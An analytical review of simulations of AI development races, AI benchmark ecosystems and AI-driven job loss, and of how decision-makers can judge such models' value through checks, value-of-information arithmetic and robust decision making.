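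Projections about AI could change behaviour in ways that make the projections less accurate or more accurate. If a simulation projects that automation will cause mass unemployment, a government may tax or limit automation, which may prevent the unemployment. A forecast that every firm will soon replace its customer-service staff with AI might persuade managers to switch without waiting for their competitors. The forecast would then look accurate partly because people had believed it.

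## Simulations of AI competition and AI evaluation, checked step by step

Models of AI risk have no record of scored forecasts. Decision-makers can still ask where a model's rules and numbers came from, whether it supports the same policies when those change, and whether researchers have compared it with behaviour outside the model. Some of the models for which these questions are easiest to answer describe a race in which developers can get ahead by neglecting safety.

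### Two race models and their advice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

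The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway. The probability that it would have won anyway is 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(e × n).

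The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1, using this formula and the corresponding ones for teams that know more.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues advise merging teams, building trust between them and being careful about what they learn of one another's progress. The advice on trust is the most reliable, because lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the model. The advice on information is much less reliable. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk in the table is 42% with openness and 56% with secrecy. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, secrecy is safer, at 33% against 42%. Merging teams can even increase the risk. If each team knows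 only its own capability, µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out these reversals. But nobody has measured enmity, or how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a government couldn't tell which advice applied to it. The model does show that more information doesn't always make a race safer.

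Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. If the prize B is large and only W rounds away, the smaller earnings along the way hardly matter, and two comparisons determine the result:

1. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round on average. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn (1 − p) × s × B/2W. Safety is therefore better for the pair if p is above 1 − 1/s.
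2. Safety spreads by imitation if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one, who takes the whole prize. Working this through, safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off. Above 78%, safe development spreads without intervention. Between the two is the "dilemma zone", the only range where unsafe development spreads and leaves developers worse off, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation only there. They also find that when the prize is distant, a regulator should encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

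The advice to leave the innovation zone alone depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. In one variant a setback also hurts rival developers, but people outside the race still don't count. If p were 20%, well inside the innovation zone, and each setback also harmed outsiders by more than a third of the prize, the combined welfare of developers and outsiders would be higher if every developer chose safety. Many people worry about AI because they expect outsiders to bear much of the harm, so the advice mostly reflects how the model defines welfare.

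With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which safety spreads unaided disappears. To their credit, Han and colleagues tested this, along with many parameter values. They had no data on real developers, and gave that as a reason for building a model. But they also called the model "directly useful for policy makers", a stronger claim than an exploratory model can support.

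### A test on people

Researchers rarely test models like these on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruiting participants online and matching them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

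A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

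Two players who always play Safe therefore each expect half the prize plus nine points, or 59. A player who always plays Unsafe against an always-Safe opponent collects 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if there is no setback. With a cap of 10%, the player has a 90% chance of keeping this, so the expected earnings are about 109. The table gives the expected earnings from six ways of playing a nine-round race.

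| Player's moves | Opponent's moves | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Applying Han and colleagues' two comparisons to these payoffs gives boundaries of 13% and 66%, so the caps of 10%, 60% and 90% each fall in a different zone. The theory predicts mostly Unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and mostly Safe play at 90%.

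Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would play Safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% cap and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

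The researchers added the 10% cap later, after people had behaved differently from the original model. The higher rate of Unsafe play at that cap is hard to interpret, because 69% of those participants were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap and 43% at the 90% cap. In a regression that allows for nationality, age and sex, the difference is not statistically significant. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the summary statistics show more Unsafe play at 10%.)

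Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe opponent, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. These results give little support to the causal claim in the paper's title, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the regressions causally.

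Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then built a new evolutionary model with four strategies. Two always make the same move, and two copy the opponent's last move but differ in how they start. They chose these strategies after seeing the regressions, and picked the strength of imitation that best fitted the results. The best fit combines weak imitation with more random experimentation. With stronger imitation, the model predicts 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe for the three caps, which is far off. A population that picked among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time, so coming close to 56% or 64% is not a demanding test. The model should be tested in a new experiment, with its parameters fixed beforehand.

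The last two rows of the table also raise doubts about how well the game represents an AI race. One Unsafe move is enough to beat an always-Safe rival, and at the 90% cap it earns 99 points instead of 59. Participants therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once, even when constant Unsafe play was ruinous. At the same cap, a player facing an always-Unsafe rival does better by losing on purpose, because only winners can suffer a setback. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts every team, which is closer to what people fear from advanced AI.

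The experiment is still the most informative test of any of these race models. It tested a falsifiable prediction, and the researchers reported plainly that the prediction failed. The result is weaker evidence about AI companies, whose managers have far more at stake than £2 and answer to boards, investors and regulators.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including the two researchers who ran the human experiment, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. They also reanalysed the human experiment's data and reproduced its main regression coefficients to within 0.002, so the published figures follow from the data.

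Before interpreting any moves, the researchers tested whether a language model could follow the game by giving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 685 questions. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules and every question about the payoff from a single round. But it identified the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, updated the state correctly after a move 22% of the time and calculated the correct expected payoff 17% of the time. A model like this could return a valid move every round without correctly tracking whether it was ahead.

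This is an excellent check that few simulations with language-model agents include. But Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, which included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models may track the race easily, but the audit doesn't show that they do.

Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human rate of 56%. But the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it barely helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. A modeller who compared only averages might have missed this difference and chosen GPT-5.4-nano to stand in for people.

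People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. A simple classifier given five rounds of moves correctly identified the player in 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's races but only 33% of people's, because people's play overlapped with that of several models.

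Claude Opus 5 imitated people poorly but played sensibly. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% cap and almost never at the higher caps. That is the better constant policy at each cap for two players who are bound to choose alike. Mutual Unsafe play earns 61 points at the 10% cap, compared with 59 for mutual Safe play, but only 27 and 7 points at the higher caps. Because Opus was playing a copy of itself, the result may be informative about races between identical AI agents, but it is not very informative about races between companies run by people.

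The models' choices also depended heavily on the persona in the prompt. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to their choices. The result of an AI race simulated with such personas therefore depends largely on which personas the researcher chooses.

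Both race models generally predict more danger as competitors are added. Pham and colleagues tested races with three, four and five players, using two of the models, and found no steady increase in danger. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

### A simulation of AI evaluation

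The most carefully checked of these simulations is about the tests that developers use to compare AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Stanford University, simulates six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 consumer segments over 40 monthly rounds. Each provider has a capability level in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety. Each benchmark, or standard test, and each consumer segment weights these areas differently. The researchers set the benchmarks' weights by hand, and based the consumers' weights on evidence about how different professions use AI and on their own judgement.

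In each round, providers divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. They learn from their scores which abilities the benchmarks reward, and consumers choose providers partly by those scores. In one set of runs, language models make the decisions for providers, funders and the regulator, and in another, those decisions follow simple written rules.

Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study whether evaluators should keep their tests private. They measured the gap between a provider's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble that benchmark. When all the tests went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning.

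A private test in this simulation weights the six areas slightly differently from its public version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning. A public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% gives it a score of 57. A private version that weights them equally gives it 60, even though the provider is no better at medicine.

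The researchers examined this result in several ways:

- They ran the written rules 50 times for each set-up and the language models 10 times. The two agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- They repeated the test with two other language models, in three runs each, as a check that the result did not depend on one of them.
- They made the tests private without changing the weights. The stable pattern disappeared, which confirms that the difference in weights causes it.
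- They took the providers' capabilities at the end of each run and rescored them with both sets of weights. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and, in the runs with written rules, more than 90% of its size.

The last check shows that little of the result depends on providers reacting to private tests. A spreadsheet with the providers' final capabilities and both sets of weights could reproduce most of it. The simulation supplied the final capabilities, which matter because the starting ones give the wrong direction for three benchmarks. But the difference in weights is an assumption, so the finding holds for real benchmarks only if their public and private versions differ in this way.

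Which benchmarks get worse also depends on other choices. If the simulation starts with a benchmark of professional expertise, the gap never widens for Clinical or Legal Reasoning in the runs with written rules. Counting only the consumers who care most about safety flips the result for 4 of the 13 benchmarks. The most familiar reason for keeping a test private is to stop developers from training on the questions, and the simulation includes this only as part of the change in weights.

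Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator and say that it doesn't predict any real market. Their hypothesis is specific enough to check. Someone with access to the public and private versions of a real benchmark could test whether the two versions reward different abilities, and whether developers who are strong in the favoured abilities do better on the private version.

### AI workers and falling demand

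Simulations of AI in the economy have had fewer checks. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), AI systems and 300 people apply for jobs at 25 firms. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and wages are fixed. The arrival of AI workers raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when they cost 70% as much as people, and by 9.2 points when they cost the same. Cheaper AI raises unemployment less in the model because it leads firms to expand, and some of the new jobs go to people.

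Fofanah varied the main assumptions, mostly one or two at a time. The most important assumption was how much more customers buy when prices fall. Across the values tested for it, the rise in unemployment ranged from 7.2 points to 0.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a version where firms couldn't create or cut jobs, unemployment rose by 23.7 points. Fofanah concludes that AI displaces workers "at every price we tested", but tested those prices with only one setting for customers' response.

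The model also assumes an unlimited supply of AI applicants, so whenever a firm turns one down, another takes its place. Even when AI costs the same as people and firms break ties in favour of people, AI ends up with 38% of the jobs. Limiting the number of AI applicants would show how much of that share is due to the unlimited supply.

The model also matches real labour markets poorly. Its published figures imply that about 28% of people are out of work before any AI arrives. Fofanah says that the parameters are stylised and don't quantify real markets, and the 28% figure is a reason to take that caveat literally.

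The model also leaves out the effect of layoffs on spending, so workers who lose their jobs don't buy less. This effect is central to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). In its mathematical model, workers spend more of their income on the industry's products than owners do, so automation reduces the demand all the firms depend on. If this effect is strong, cheap AI might not lead firms to expand, and Fofanah's most surprising result could disappear. Wages don't adjust in either model, although falling wages were the main finding of the simulated gig market described earlier.

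*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also describes a spiral of automation and falling demand. It draws on US data showing that workers' share of national income has long been falling, with early evidence that wages are lagging in occupations exposed to AI. These findings are useful checks on parts of the argument, but both could be true without a spiral ever starting.

Some modellers use the term "validation" more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates 500 financial institutions and 1,000 other traders over about 20 years of trading. It lists "out-of-sample validation" among the simulation's purposes, but this means running the model under conditions its equations don't cover, not comparing it with data from real markets.

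*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) makes a more meaningful comparison, between the spending of simulated agents and that of real households. A hundred language-model agents run a simulated town, and a ledger ensures that no money appears or vanishes. When the agents received a windfall, they spent 3% to 4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%. The simulation therefore fails as a model of a human town, at least for questions about spending. Its builders could discover this only because they chose a quantity that economists had already measured in people.

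### Which checks the models have faced

The table covers the six studies that show most clearly how modellers have handled each step.

| Study | Source of the inputs | What changing the assumptions did | Comparison with outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Assumed | Could reverse the advice on secrecy and on merging teams | Not attempted |
| Han and colleagues | Assumed | Moved the boundaries between zones and removed one zone | Failed: people were no safer at the 90% cap than at 60% |
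| Fernández Domingos and Han, four-strategy model | Strategies and best-fit settings chosen after the experiment | Weaker imitation was needed to fit the data | Fits the original data; no test on new data |
| Pham and colleagues | Real language models as players | Personas changed play greatly | Failed as a copy of people, especially in variety |
| Dave and colleagues | Partly data, partly judgement | Main pattern mostly held; the benchmarks affected could change | Not attempted |
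| Fofanah | Assumed | Moved the rise in unemployment between 0.3 and 23.7 points | Not attempted; unemployment before AI is unrealistic |

None of the six simulations has been tested by comparing a forecast about real AI companies, benchmarks or jobs with a baseline. That would be the wrong test for most of them, since their makers claim only to explore a mechanism. But without such a test, nobody should quote their numbers as estimates.

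Models of gradual disempowerment are at an even earlier stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the process as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. To turn this into a simulation, a modeller would have to quantify every arrow. Fofanah's results show how hard it is to quantify even the arrow from widespread use to lost jobs.

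*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human influence, from 0 for none to 1 for strong and effective influence. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This distinction is helpful because a simulation that only counted AI systems' decisions could not be used to distinguish delegation from disempowerment. The paper acknowledges that placing a society on the scale would involve value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

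In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call for models of mixed human and AI societies calibrated with experiments and field data. The group includes some of the researchers behind the race models. They also ask how to connect short experiments with changes that take many years. For example, the race experiment with human participants took about 20 minutes, so it could show how people respond to a rival's last move, but not whether a company that starts cutting corners would still be doing so ten years later.

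## When a simulation result should change a decision

A simulation of AI agents is relevant to a decision only if its result could change which action somebody should choose. It could pass every check and still be useless to a regulator who would do the same thing whatever the result. Decision analysts measure this relevance with the value of information, which is how much better off people can expect to be if they see a result before they choose.

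### What a model is worth to a regulator

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a market of AI agents is fragile. A fragile market will collapse at a cost of 50 unless the regulator buys a safeguard for 10. If the regulator has no model, doing nothing has an expected loss of 15 (30% of 50), so the safeguard is worth buying.

Now suppose a simulation gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether the market is fragile or sound. The regulator can work out what a result of "safe" would mean:

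1. The chance that the market is fragile and the result is wrongly "safe" is 30% × 40% = 12%.
2. The chance that the market is sound and the result is "safe" is 70% × 60% = 42%.
3. A "safe" result therefore comes up 54% of the time, and the market is fragile in 12/54, or 22%, of those cases.
4. Going without the safeguard would then have an expected loss of 11 (22% of 50), which is still more than 10.

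A result of "danger" only strengthens the case for the safeguard. The regulator should buy the safeguard whatever the result, so the simulation has no value for this decision, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss.

With an accuracy of 80%, a "safe" result leaves a collapse risk of just under 10% and an expected loss of about 5, so the regulator can skip the safeguard. On average, the regulator pays 3.8 for safeguards and loses 3 to collapses that the simulation missed. The total of 6.8 is 3.2 less than the cost of always buying the safeguard, so the simulation is worth 3.2. The break-even accuracy is about 63%.

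The table shows how the value changes with the decision.

| Chance that the market is fragile | Cost of a collapse | Accuracy of the simulation | Value of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 30% | 50 | 100% | 7 |
| 20% | 50 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 500 | 80% | 0 |

In the fourth row, the expected loss equals the price of the safeguard, so the regulator starts out undecided and even a weak simulation can determine the choice. In the last row, the possible loss is so large that a simulation would need to be more than 95% accurate for a "safe" result to justify going without the safeguard. A simulation of a catastrophe is therefore unlikely to be a good reason to drop a cheap precaution. It is more likely to change the decision when the precaution is expensive. If the safeguard cost 200 and a collapse cost 500, the regulator would not buy the safeguard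 at an initial expected loss of 150. A "danger" result from a simulation with 80% accuracy would raise the expected loss to 316, which is enough to justify buying it.

Overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to a simulation's value. In the earlier example, a collapse costs 50 and a safeguard costs 10. A simulation that catches every fragile market but clears only half of the sound ones is right 65% of the time and worth 3.5. One that clears every sound market but misses half of the fragile ones is right 85% of the time but worth only 1, because missing a collapse costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard.

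Weather forecasters know how often they are right because they have made millions of forecasts. A simulation of a society without precedent has no such record, so the regulator has to guess its accuracy. If the simulation is equally likely to be 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss, the regulator should treat it as 65% accurate, which makes it worth 0.35. If the chance that it is 80% accurate is only one in three, it is worth nothing.

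### Looking for actions that work in many versions

Instead of guessing how likely each future is, a decision-maker can look for an action that does acceptably in most of them. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it for cases in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the likelihood of future events. They describe it as running the usual analysis backward, because it starts with a plan and searches for the futures in which the plan fails:

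1. The decision-makers set out their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find the conditions that separate the runs in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of protecting the plan against those conditions, and often return to the first step with a better plan.

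In 2007 RAND applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California whose long-range plan ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated cases, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were this high only if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Reviewing the plan every five years, and acting if the gap between supply and demand grew too wide, cut the number of these cases to about 30. The agency adopted these reviews along with more recycling and more storage for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

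Their other case concerned a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Congress wanted to know whether renewing it would save taxpayers money. Of 17 uncertain parameters, the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay none of the uninsured losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Assuming almost any other share would have reversed their conclusion. Nobody could predict what Congress would do, but the analysis showed that the case against renewal depended on an implausible assumption. Congress renewed the guarantee. By RAND's own assessment, the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

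The method also works with agent-based models. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early example that compared a carbon tax with a tax combined with technology subsidies. The combination could do better if energy users had varied preferences and either the technologies had increasing returns to scale or users learned about them by adopting them. A government could look for evidence on those conditions without first settling on a forecast of the climate or the economy.

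### Who chooses the versions?

One objection is that the modeller chooses which futures to include. Suppose the regulator can do nothing, buy the safeguard now for 10, or pay 2 for monitoring and buy the safeguard only if warning signs appear. The table shows each option's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best option in the same version of the market.

| Option | Sound market | Collapse with warning signs | Collapse without warning |
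|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Buy the safeguard now | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor first | 2 | 2 | 42 |

If the regulator accepts a regret of up to 5, buying now and monitoring first are each acceptable in two of the three versions. Adding a second version of the sound market would put monitoring ahead by three to two, while adding a second version of the sudden collapse instead would put buying now ahead by the same margin. If the regulator accepts a regret of up to 10, buying now is acceptable in every version.

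The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad raised two problems with the method. Counting futures seems to treat them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. They also found no guidance on how small a regret must be to be acceptable, so users apparently set the limit themselves. They added that the method was too new to have a track record of better decisions.

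In practice, the choice of futures seems to matter more in some cases than in others. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compared four sets of scenarios for the Upper Colorado River Basin. One centred on recent history, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of the distant past, and one covered the full range of the other three. The results differed on which water users were most secure and which factors mattered most, so a planner who had used only one set might have monitored the wrong things. According to Eos, the researchers advise planners to consider many competing hypotheses. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), from the DMDU Society, the professional society for this kind of analysis, also acknowledges that such studies "may not be so neutral after all".

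More encouragingly, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) found in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* that, on a standard test problem about a lake, the choice of scenarios greatly changed how robust each option appeared but had little effect on the options' ranking, which is what matters to someone who only has to pick one. But this was one small problem, and the regulator's table shows that a ranking can change too.

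*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using these methods in AI governance. Think tanks would share a software model, generate thousands of scenarios and design policies that do well almost regardless of what happens. The variety of the scenarios matters more than their number, because anything the shared model holds fixed, such as property rights, stays fixed in every scenario. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, favours using several models and involving the public and decision-makers in the analysis. One way to do this would be to let a policy's opponents choose some of the models, since they have the strongest motive to find one in which the policy fails.

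### Are explicit models better than mental ones?

Defenders of uncertain simulations often reply that relying on unaided judgment is worse. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this case to a committee of the US Congress in 1970. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) argues that every law already rests on a model in the legislators' heads, so people can only choose between models. Mental models are vague, they shift mid-conversation, and people who appear to agree may hold different ones. Forrester thought that people often describe a system correctly but misjudge how it will behave. His team simulated troubled companies using the companies' own policies and often found that those policies were causing the trouble, which managers usually blamed on outside forces.

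This is a good reason to write assumptions down and work out what follows from them, but not to expect the computer's answer to be more accurate than informed judgement. The regulator's 30% comes from a mental model, but a simulation that is right 60% of the time still shouldn't change a decision based on that 30%. Forrester also believed that the main problem was people's inability to see the consequences of what they already knew, rather than a lack of data. That may have been true of the companies he studied, but it is not true of a society run largely by AI, for which most of the data don't exist yet.

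Forrester's own models show how an explicit model can mislead. His urban model, which he built after discussions with a former mayor of Boston, simulated the growth and decline of a city's industry, housing and population. He used it to examine job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing, and found that these policies ranged from ineffective to harmful. In the model, low-cost housing attracted more poor people than the city had jobs for and took up land that employers could have used.

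Much of this follows from one assumption, that people keep moving to a city until it is no more attractive than anywhere else. Under that rule, any local improvement draws in newcomers until something else gets worse. The rule also makes it easy to overlook who benefits, since a family that moves to the city for cheap housing may be better off than before even if the city's average income falls. Forrester said his results confirmed and explained decades of urban history, but reproducing a known decline doesn't show that the four programmes caused it.

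In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) notes drily that an observer might say the simulation matched Forrester's politics. He adds that one poor modelling choice can also make a simulation go badly wrong if small changes have large effects in it. He says Forrester's predictions about cities did not come true, and neither did the doom predicted in *The Limits to Growth*, which a team led by Dennis Meadows based on Forrester's world model.

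It is too early to judge the collapse forecast of the *Limits to Growth* world model against events. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, points out that the model's scenarios did not predict a collapse by the end of the twentieth century. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), welfare in the "business as usual" scenario stops rising around 2020 and collapse sets in around 2030. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model to recent data and still got a collapse in the coming decade, though most of the peaks were higher and a few years later.

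But the comparisons so far do little to support the forecast of collapse. Welfare in the scenario rose until about 2020, as it would have if the existing trend had continued. *Update to limits to growth*, an earlier comparison, found that two scenarios came closest to the data, as Nebel and colleagues report. One assumes more natural resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a gentler decline. After fifty years the data still fit both scenarios, and a government in 1972 could not have waited that long to decide what to do about pollution.

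Recht is more convincing about why such models persuade people. He cites the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that users came to trust simulations partly because they could change the settings and watch different worlds unfold. Forrester's approach eventually led to the game SimCity. Language-model agents are even more engaging, because a user can question the simulated people. Recht accepts their use inside a prediction system, such as one that recommends products, if its developers test the whole system on real customers. He objects to treating that success as a reason to study simulated people instead of real ones. Explore Policy, the proposed simulator in which users would vary the starting conditions of a society, could be persuasive in the same way, so it would help its users to write down beforehand which result would change their minds.

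### A manifesto and a more modest use

During the first months of the pandemic, 22 researchers published a set of rules for using models responsibly. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, ask modellers and the people who rely on them to:

- Examine the assumptions by varying everything uncertain at once. One British transport model relies on a guess at how many people will travel in each car in thirty years' time.
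- Resist adding detail for its own sake. A model of the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but its makers did not know to within a factor of 1,000 how long water would take to reach the waste.
- Match the model to its purpose and be open about the values in it. The US Army Corps of Engineers justified beach projects with a model that could not realistically predict how waves erode beaches.
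- Avoid false precision. Report 9 gave 510,000 deaths if nobody acted, but varying just one parameter gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.
- Admit ignorance, and be willing to tell a politician that no number can answer the question.

Saltelli and colleagues say that predictions typically become less accurate as modellers add more phenomena, yet they praise weather models, which are among the most detailed models there are. Forecasters can use that much detail because they find out every day whether it helps. Modellers of AI risk don't have that daily check, so they have a much stronger reason to keep their models small.

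The manifesto also says that politicians must not use models to avoid accountability. This matters when a simulation influences policy, as Report 9 did when it helped move the British government towards suppression. A model can help estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but ministers still have to decide how much hardship is acceptable in return.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, calls agent-based models "all-purpose scenario generators" whose numbers nobody should take at face value. He argues that tiny changes in a model's rules can abruptly change the overall outcome. The probability of a rare event can therefore depend so heavily on the parameters that nobody can know it in practice. But modellers may still use a simulation to discover a way for a crash to happen that nobody had imagined.

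A discovery like that can be useful even if the model is inaccurate, provided that somebody can check it by other means. For example, supervisors could examine the dangerous small banks that the Mexican simulation identified. But a program can generate scenarios much faster than people can check them, and many will result from quirks of the code. People should usually investigate a new scenario before acting on it.

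Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a similar argument about AI regulation. He expects companies to adapt to rules, for instance by splitting up a high-risk system so that each part falls below the threshold for regulation. He wants regulators to simulate rules before introducing them to reveal such responses, not to predict how common they will be. If a simulation exposed such a loophole, lawyers could confirm it by reading the draft, and closing it would take little effort, so the regulator would not need to know how many companies would have used it.

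### Who could act on a simulation of AI risk

The people best placed to use a simulation of AI risk face quite different choices.

| Who | A choice they face | An output that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory | Release an agent to all customers at once, or in stages | Whether a shared fault would spread faster than staff could withdraw the agent |
| A regulator | Require a safeguard, such as a trading halt or a limit on links between agents | Losses with and without the safeguard, in several rival versions of the market |
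| A research funder | Which unknown quantity to measure next | Which unknowns most often reverse the choice of policy |

Each of these outputs would help someone compare options, whereas a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe would help only if the modeller also showed how it changes with the action taken. The estimated difference between two options can also be more reliable than either estimate alone, if the same error affects both equally.

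Laboratories have the best data, since they can run copies of their own agents and read their own logs. But a laboratory may bear only part of the loss from a collapse. If a collapse would cost society 50 and the laboratory 8, the laboratory would not pay 10 for the safeguard even if it knew the market was fragile. No simulation would change that choice, so changing it would take a regulator, or a law that made the laboratory liable for more of the damage.

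A regulator could compare safeguards much as central banks compare lending limits, but it should be wary if the comparison depends on a rule nobody has checked. For example, the case for limiting links reverses in Watts's cascade model if one contact is enough to make an agent switch. Until someone tests which rule real agents follow, a temporary trading halt is easier to defend than a limit on links, provided it works under both rules and the regulator can easily withdraw it.

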